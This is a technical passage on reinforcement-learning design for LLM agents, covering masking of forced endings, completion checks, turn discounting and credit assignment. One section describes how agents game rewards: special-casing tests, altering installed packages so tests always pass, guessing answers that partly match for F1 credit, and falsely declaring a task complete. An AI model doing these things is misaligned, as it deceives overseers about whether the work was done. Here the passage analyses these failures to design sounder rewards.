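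The mask leaves out tool outputs, because the policy did not choose them. If $h_n$ is everything the model has read and written before turn $n$, and $N$ is the number of turns, the policy gradient becomes

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[R \sum_{n=1}^{N} \sum_{i} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{n,i} \mid h_n, y_{n,<i})\right]$$

where $y_{n,i}$ is the $i$-th token that the model writes in turn $n$. The final reward multiplies the terms for all the EOS tokens in the run, although only the last one ends the episode.

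The choice between submitting and making another tool call now determines when the episode ends, as EOS did in a single answer. If the agent submits with the same probability $u$ at every turn, the average run has $1/u$ turns. A run of $N$ turns with advantage $A$ then moves the logit for submitting by $A(1-uN)$, which is the earlier toy formula with turns in place of tokens. A run that never submits moves it by $-AuN$.

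### One coding task from prompt to hidden tests

Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025) describes a programming agent with 32 billion parameters, trained by reinforcement learning on about 4,500 tasks from real software projects. The agent has four tools, one each for running shell commands, searching the code, viewing and editing files, and declaring the task finished.

Suppose the prompt asks such an agent to repair a date parser that crashes on an empty string. With the instructions, the prompt is 1,000 tokens long. A short run might look like this:

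| Turn | Action | Tokens written | Tokens returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search for the parser | 150 | 400 |
| 2 | Open the file | 100 | 1,500 |
| 3 | Edit the function | 600 | 50 |
| 4 | Run the project's own tests | 200 | 850 |
| 5 | Call the finish tool | 150 | 0 |

The finish tool ends the episode, and a program then runs hidden tests on the changed code. These include tests that failed before the patch and tests that already passed. Together AI gives a reward of 1 if the patch passes all the selected tests and 0 otherwise. The tests must finish within five minutes in training, compared with 30 in the official evaluation, so a correct but slow patch can receive 0.

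The final context holds 5,000 tokens: 1,000 from the prompt, 2,800 from tool output, and 1,200 written by the agent. GRPO assigns the same advantage to all the agent's tokens and none to the rest.

This run consists of five requests to the model, each of which repeats the conversation so far. As separate samples, they total 15,550 tokens. Fu and colleagues merge a request into a later one that begins with the same text, which reduces this run to one sample of 5,000 tokens. On AppWorld, where agents operate simulated apps, merging made model updates 6.25 times faster on average.

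Merging requests into one training sample can change the context of later turns. For example, Qwen3's chat format removes the reasoning of earlier turns when a new turn begins. If the merged sample restores that reasoning, the optimiser computes the probabilities of later turns in a context that the model never had. Merging requests only when their tokens match exactly keeps such requests separate, but takes more computation.

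The choice of sample also affects each run's weight in the loss. *TAPO* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports that recent methods usually treat each step as an independent sample that carries the advantage of its whole run. If the loss then averages over all samples equally, a run of 20 turns has four times the weight of a run of five. If the loss instead uses one merged sample per run and averages each over its own tokens, the two runs have the same weight.

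### Deciding whether the task is done

A submit call only shows that the agent has stopped working. Something else has to decide whether it succeeded, and a mistake in that check becomes part of what training rewards:

| Completion check | What it can reward when it is wrong |
|---|---|
| Tests on the final state | Passing the tests without doing the task |
| Match with a known answer | Lucky guesses and answers that only resemble the right one |
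| Judge model | Work that looks complete or reports its own success convincingly |
| The agent's own declaration | Declaring success at once |

Tests on the final state leave the agent free to choose its method. In the date example, the agent could add a special case for the empty string and leave the parser broken for a string of spaces. If the hidden tests include only the empty string, this patch earns a reward of 1. An agent that can change the test environment could also alter an installed package so that a test always passes. PSRL's *SWE Agentic RL*, the documentation of a training system, describes an option to grade the submitted patch in a fresh container. Changes outside the patch then don't affect the grade, but a patch containing the special case still passes.

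Research questions with short answers can be scored against a known answer. *SynPlanResearch-R1* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains agents to search the web and read pages, and scores their answers by F1, which measures how many words the given and correct answers share. A well-formatted answer earns its F1 score plus 0.2 if there is any overlap, and 0 if there is none. If the correct answer is "Michael Jackson", that answer earns 1.2, while "Janet Jackson" has an F1 score of 0.5 and earns 0.7. The agent can therefore gain from guessing a wrong name that shares a word with the correct one. It also earns the full reward, without any research, for an answer it already knew.

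Open-ended tasks often have no such answer. For these, Moonshot AI trained its model Kimi K2.5 using graded scores from judge models, according to Schmid's *How Kimi, Cursor, and Chroma Train Agentic Models with RL*.

*DeepSWE* measures how often a judge can be wrong. After training, the agent made 16 attempts at each task in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. A selector then chose one attempt per task, using both a model trained to recognise correct patches and tests written by another model. At least one attempt passed the official tests on 71.0% of the tasks, but the selected attempt passed on only 59.0%. The selector therefore chose a wrong patch on about 17% of the tasks that had a correct one.

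If this selector had supplied the training reward, those wrong patches would have ranked highest in their groups. The error rate could also grow during training as the policy learned which patches the selector picks. The selector was still useful, since a single attempt succeeded only 42.2% of the time.

Rewarding the agent for declaring success would be the worst choice, because it can do so in its first turn. An agent can also learn to declare success too early when the completion check is sound. In *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice*, Su, Kumar and colleagues (2026) trained agents to imitate a copy of themselves that saw additional instructions for the task. In one example, the copy solved a music task in two turns because the instructions named the right source of data. The trained agent, without these instructions, consulted the wrong source, declared the task complete before computing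 anything, and submitted a variable that it had never assigned.

The environment's tests would have rejected this result, but the imitation loss did not use them. The agent learned to end quickly and confidently without the information that had justified doing so. Su and colleagues report that some agents trained this way performed worse than the untrained model, but they don't measure how often the agents declared success falsely.

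### Which forced endings to punish

Limits on agent runs vary widely. Zeng and colleagues allow eight turns for a research question. NVIDIA's *SWE-RL (Stages 2.1–2.2)*, a guide to training programming agents, lists limits of 200 turns, 3,600 seconds and 196,608 tokens. The rules for runs that end without a submission differ as well:

| Ending | DeepSWE | SynPlanResearch-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Submission, correct | Reward of 1 | Reward of up to 1.2 |
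| Submission, wrong | Reward of 0 | Reward of 0 |
| Turn limit or full context | Mask | Mask, but count −0.2 in the group statistics |
| Generation takes over 20 minutes | Mask | No separate rule |
| Malformed tool call | No separate rule | End the run with a reward of −0.2 |

DAPO's overlong filtering masks episodes that fill the context. Together AI's compact filtering also masks those that reach the turn limit or time out, mainly to avoid reinforcing accidental successes. For example, an agent may repair the code within ten turns without noticing, then edit unrelated files until it reaches the turn limit. If the tests still pass, an unmasked reward of 1 reinforces all of those edits.

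Such a reward would also make the agent less likely to submit, just as rewarding a correct answer that never ends makes a model less likely to stop. With the mask, success counts only when the agent submits, which removes both effects.

In an experiment with a 14-billion-parameter model, filtering prevented or delayed a collapse of the reward, which supports the rule. Together AI also credits filtering with reducing unnecessary reasoning within each turn, because responses became shorter while runs took more turns. The evidence for this second effect is weaker because the run with filtering had no matching run without it.

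Scoring every unsubmitted run as 0 would also remove the accidental rewards, but it would put pressure on the agent to submit early. Zeng and colleagues had the opposite aim, because their agents tended to answer after too few searches. About 10% to 15% of their runs reached a limit. They compared masking these runs with treating them as failures, and also tried a limit of six turns instead of eight:

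| Test (scores from 0 to 1) | Masked, 8 turns | Treated as failures, 8 turns | Masked, 6 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of four multi-step question sets | 0.650 | 0.631 | 0.624 |
| GPQA | 0.475 | 0.457 | 0.438 |
| WebWalkerQA | 0.474 | 0.432 | 0.456 |
| GAIA, four attempts | 0.510 | 0.497 | 0.502 |

Masking scored higher on all four, although some of the gaps are small. In the long-reasoning experiments, a penalty worked better when, as here, testing used the same limits as training and a run that reached the limit counted as a failure. The models' starting behavior may explain the different result. A penalty for running over helps a model that writes too much, but it pushes an agent that already stops searching too soon to stop even sooner.

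The masked runs still influence the update through the group statistics. If 14 of the 16 runs in a group give wrong answers for a reward of 0 and the other two reach a limit for a reward of −0.2, each wrong answer has an advantage of +0.38. Masking removes the negative contributions of the two runs that reached a limit, so the group's whole update reinforces wrong answers. If those two runs had received a reward of 0 or been left out of the statistics, the group would have had no effect.

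The agent in *SynPlanResearch-R1* also has little chance to learn that it is limited to eight turns, because the prompt doesn't mention the limit and the masked runs contribute no loss of their own.

When the agent made a malformed tool call, Zeng and colleagues at first returned the error message and let the run continue. This worked reasonably well for their 8-billion-parameter model, but the 4-billion-parameter model often collapsed after about 40 training steps, producing so many malformed calls that training crashed. Zeng and colleagues then ended the run at the first malformed call, with a reward of −0.2 and no mask.

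They don't explain the collapse. One plausible cause is that GRPO gives every turn of a run the same advantage, so if an agent makes a malformed call, tries again and succeeds, the update reinforces the faulty call too. Under the stricter rule, a run with a malformed call can never count as successful. But the agent then gets no practice at recovering from such errors, a skill it may need after training.

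These two rules suggest a general distinction between the agent's own mistakes and failures it didn't cause. Penalizing a malformed call teaches the agent something useful, while penalizing it for a failed server only adds noise. Timeouts can fall into either group, because the cause may be a busy machine or an endless loop that the agent wrote. Masking all timeouts lets an agent that is doing badly on a task avoid a penalty by running a command that waits for an hour.

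When a crash occurs, Fu and colleagues let the program that runs the agent abort the episode, which the training system then discards. If long runs crash more often, the remaining data contains too few of them, including successful ones. For example, with a 1% risk of a crash at every turn, 90% of runs that need ten turns finish without crashing, but only 37% of those that need 100 do.

### Discounting by turn

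Trainers can discount an agent's reward once per turn instead of once per token. In Moonshot AI's *Kimi Researcher*, a description of a research agent, turn $n$ of a correct run with $N$ turns receives

$$G_n = \gamma^{\,N-n} R$$

The aim of discounting is to find the answer with less exploration. With an illustrative $\gamma = 0.95$, the first turn of a correct run receives 0.81 if the run has five turns and 0.38 if it has 20. The last turn receives 1 in both cases.

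The break-even rule for tokens also applies to turns. An agent that would be right half the time if it stopped now gains from five more turns only if they raise its accuracy above about 65%. Moonshot AI applies the discount only to correct runs, so a failing agent can't reduce a penalty by prolonging the episode.

Discounting by turn does not penalize long turns. Ten short searches discount the final reward more than one turn with 10,000 tokens of reasoning, even if they use far less computation. The agent may therefore learn to reason longer before it acts, or to put several commands into one call. This is useful if tool calls are slow or expensive, but if tokens are the main expense, the discount encourages the agent to save turns when it should save tokens.

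### Spreading the final reward over turns

Without a discount, GRPO gives the same credit to every turn. If an agent finds the right document in its third turn but misreads it in its twentieth, the update discourages the useful search as much as the mistake.

Measurements by Su and colleagues suggest that only a few turns matter in many tasks. They gave agents a short instruction for tasks that the original model could not solve, and measured how much the instruction raised the probability of each action in successful runs. In 78% of the runs, exactly one turn accounted for at least a fifth of the total change, and no run had more than three such turns. The agent would have taken many of the other actions without the instruction, so most of the credit in these runs goes to turns that did not decide the outcome.

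One way to separate good turns from bad ones is to compare what different runs did in the same situation. GiGPO, as Li and colleagues describe it, groups the steps at which several runs of a task received the same observation, compares the discounted returns from those steps, and adds the result to the ordinary GRPO advantage. In ALFWorld, a simulated household, this raised a 7-billion-parameter model's success rate from 77.6% to 90.8%.

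*TRACE* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested the same method on long web searches, where it did worse than GRPO for both models. A likely reason is that rooms in a simulated house recur across runs, while search agents write different queries and rarely receive identical results.

*TRACE* instead measures progress within a single run. After every tool call, a frozen copy of the original model reads the run so far and computes the probability of the correct answer. Let $\ell_k$ be the average log-probability per token of that answer after $k$ calls, and let $\epsilon$ be a small constant. The remaining gap is $d_k = \epsilon - \ell_k$, and the next call earns

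$$\delta_k = \log \frac{d_k}{d_{k+1}}$$

A call's reward is positive if the call makes the correct answer more likely. For example, if $\ell$ goes from −4 to −2, stays at −2, and then rises to −0.5 over three calls, the rewards with $\epsilon = 0.1$ are 0.67, 0 and 1.25. Their sum, 1.92, depends only on the first and last values of $\ell$, so the agent can't increase it by adding useless calls.

A search often helps only when the agent opens one of the results. *TRACE* therefore averages each call's credit with that of the next two, multiplying by 0.8 for every turn of delay. The three calls now receive 0.60, 0.56 and 1.25, before the method adds a share of the final outcome to the last turns. The second call contributed nothing but receives credit because a useful call followed it. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that the averaging gives up the exact protection against padding.

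They combined these turn rewards with GRPO's advantage and trained two models with up to 60 tool calls per run. The 4-billion-parameter model averaged 34.0 on four research tests, compared with 29.5 with GRPO alone, and the 30-billion-parameter model averaged 38.1, compared with 32.5. Scores improved on every test, although each figure comes from a single training run. The method needs a short known answer, since a frozen model can't easily score progress towards a long report or a software repair in this way.

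PPO can distribute credit with its critic, but at $\lambda = 0.95$ that credit fades almost completely over a turn of 200 tokens. Ren, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, let it fade once per turn instead:

$$A_n = \sum_{j=0}^{N-n} \lambda^j\, \delta_{n+j}$$

$\delta_n$ is the change in the predicted reward from the start of turn $n$ to the start of the next. For the last turn, it is the final reward minus the prediction. With the paper's setting of $\lambda = 0.8$, a change five turns later has a weight of 0.33, however long the turns are. The method then raises the credit of some tokens within a turn and lowers that of others, keeping the turn's average at $A_n$.

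For the 4-billion-parameter model, the success rates on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of difficult search questions, were:

| Method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 39.34% |
| PPO | 40.85% |
| New method, same credit for all tokens in a turn | 41.80% |
| New method, complete | 48.08% |

Turn-level credit alone improved on PPO by only one point. Most of the gain appeared when the method also distinguished between tokens within a turn, so the table does not support treating a turn as one indivisible action. Ren and colleagues took each result from the best checkpoint of a single training run, which makes all the figures somewhat optimistic. Still, the complete method scored highest on all nine measures at both model sizes.

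Critics also did better in their experiments with agents than in the earlier experiment on mathematics, where a critic barely improved on the group average. On Automation Bench, which checks the final state of automated office work, PPO raised the smaller model's success rate to 11.67%, compared with 4.33% for GRPO. One reason could be that tool outputs give a critic clear evidence of progress. In a typical run, 89.5% of the variation in the critic's predictions was between turns rather than within them. But PPO did worse than GRPO on two of the three search tests, so the advantage depends on the task.

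### When the context is reset

Long runs can fill the context window before the agent finishes the task. Some agents then write a summary, discard the old text and continue from the summary. If an agent does this at turn 20 and submits its answer at turn 30, all 30 turns are still one episode because the same final reward covers them. Replacing the old text with a summary only changes $h_n$, the text that later turns depend on.

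In the system by Fu and colleagues, such a run produces more than one training sample. The requests after the reset no longer begin with the earlier conversation, so the program can't merge the two parts. The samples belong to the same episode and share its outcome. The summary appears in both. Its tokens count in the loss in the first sample, where the agent wrote it, but are masked in the second because they are part of the input.

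Trainers have other options for the part before the reset, and each teaches the agent something different about writing summaries:

| Treatment | Reward for the first 20 turns | Effect on the summary |
|---|---|---|
| One episode | The final reward | Improves if good summaries lead to correct answers |
| Train only on the last part | None | Gets no direct training |
| Two separate episodes | A reward of its own, such as a judge's score | Improves by the judge's standard |

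Only the first option connects the summary to the result that depended on it. The credit is coarse, because a good summary gets a negative advantage if the agent later makes an unrelated mistake. A critic could assign credit more precisely. If it predicted a reward of 0.7 just before the summary and 0.4 just after the reset, the difference of −0.3 would count against the summary, as long as the training code carried the prediction across the reset.

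The code also has to calculate advantages per episode, not per sample. For example, if one of four episodes is correct and has four samples because of three resets, and the three wrong episodes have one sample each, the success rate is 25% and the correct episode's advantage is 1.73. If the code treats each sample as a separate episode, the success rate appears to be 57% and the advantage falls to 0.87. Averaging the loss over samples would distort the update further by giving the correct episode four times the weight of each wrong one. If a failed episode has the most samples, it gets the extra weight instead.

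Discounting by turn needs the same care. At $\gamma = 0.95$, the summary at turn 20 should receive $0.95^{10}$, or 0.60, of the final reward. If the code restarts its turn count at the reset and treats turn 20 as the end of a run, the summary and the turns before it receive too much reward. The agent could then reduce the discount on a long search by resetting its context more often.

Agents can also avoid filling their context by giving parts of a task to sub-agents, each with its own context. Schmid reports that Kimi K2.5 answered 78.4% of the questions in BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches, with sub-agents, compared with 60.6% for a single agent. Sub-agents also work in parallel and can read more in total, so the difference doesn't measure the benefit of separate contexts alone. Sub-agents raise the same question about rewards as a reset does. A sub-agent that shares the final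 reward learns to help with the whole task, but mistakes in contexts it had no access to also lower its reward.
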